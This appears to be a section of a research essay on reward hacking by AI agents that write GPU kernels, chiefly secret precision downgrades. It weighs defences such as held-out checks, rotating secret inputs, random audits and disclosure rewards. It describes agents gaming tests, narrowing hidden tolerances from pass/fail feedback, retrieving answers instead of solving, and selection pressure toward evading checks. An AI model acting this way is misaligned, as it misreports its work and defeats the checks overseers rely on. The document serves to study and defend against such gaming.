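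*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. One agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another, which sees only public scores as it works. The system keeps a rewrite only if results improve on private data. After eight days, the researchers tested the agents on GPU kernels, which hadn't been part of the selection. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed.

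That is encouraging, but the test had only 38 cases, and hacks fell from about 21 to 12. No comparison run selected agents on public scores, so the improvement may have come from something else, such as a new prompt reminding the model that a private test would score its solutions. The researchers also defined hacking by lost speed in training programs, as in the workshop paper, so the result may not carry over to reduced precision.

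*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting hacks in ordinary programming tasks. Held-out tests improved detection only minimally, while a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

A held-out check also can't discourage downgrades during training, because the agent's score doesn't depend on it. It can only measure how common they are and keep bad kernels out of use. If developers repeatedly discard models that fail the check, they start selecting for models that evade it, though more slowly than if they trained on it directly.

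The best checks to include in the reward are those that code can pass only by doing what the contract requires. For example, the two-term dot product whose exact answer is 0.25, placed at random positions, forces a kernel to keep the small remainder in every call that might contain the test. A search for format names is a poor choice for the reward because code can pass it just by avoiding the names. It is more useful outside the reward, where agents have no reason to avoid them.

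**Secret and rotating inputs.** One defense from the hacker-fixer loop was unpredictable random seeds, but Zhong and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the seeds alone. Using new inputs for every submission doesn't hide a fixed tolerance, because an agent learns something about it from every pass or fail. Ten well-chosen submissions could narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The benchmark should therefore publish the tolerance and keep only the inputs secret.

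**Random deep audits** apply a stronger test to a random share of the kernels that passed. The check above catches only 20% of downgrades made through library settings. If a full trace of the arithmetic caught 95% of the remaining downgrades it examined, the harness would have to audit 37% of passing kernels to reach the 48% detection threshold with no penalty. With a penalty of 2.5, the threshold would be 24%, and the harness would have to audit only about 5% of passing kernels, provided the penalty keeps its full effect in training.

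Audits can reveal problems that a score doesn't show. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an agent read the records of how models solved a set of software problems. In 63% of one model's successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the sources of these answers, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. An auditor of kernels could read the agent's reasoning in the same way, but given what Google and OpenAI found, the results should not be used in the training reward.

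**Disclosure.** An agent could earn partial credit for stating where it reduced precision. This makes checking easier, because the declared method implies a particular instruction count to check against, and a false declaration is a clear violation.

The reward for disclosing a downgrade is difficult to set, though. With 20% detection and a penalty of 2.5, a hidden downgrade earns 1.5 on average, so a disclosed one has to earn more than that. But an honest FP32 kernel earns only 1.3, so the agent would stop writing FP32 kernels. If audits raise detection to 40%, the hidden downgrade earns 0.5, and a reward of 1 for disclosure works because it is between 0.5 and 1.3. Rewarding disclosure can therefore supplement good detection but not replace it.

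A separate low-precision track avoids part of this problem by comparing TF32 kernels only with a TF32 baseline. The BF16 comparison in *KernelBench-Verified* shows that such a track can reward better code, but that comparison didn't test whether agents became less likely to hide precision downgrades.

Agents also still have an incentive to enter TF32 kernels in the FP32 track. If TF32 is five times as fast as FP32, a kernel that only switches to TF32 earns a reward of 1.3 in the TF32 track. In the FP32 track it earns 5.3 if undetected, or 4.2 on average if 20% of such kernels are caught and lose their reward without further penalty. The FP32 track needs the same checks as before, but it no longer has to accommodate developers who openly want to use TF32.
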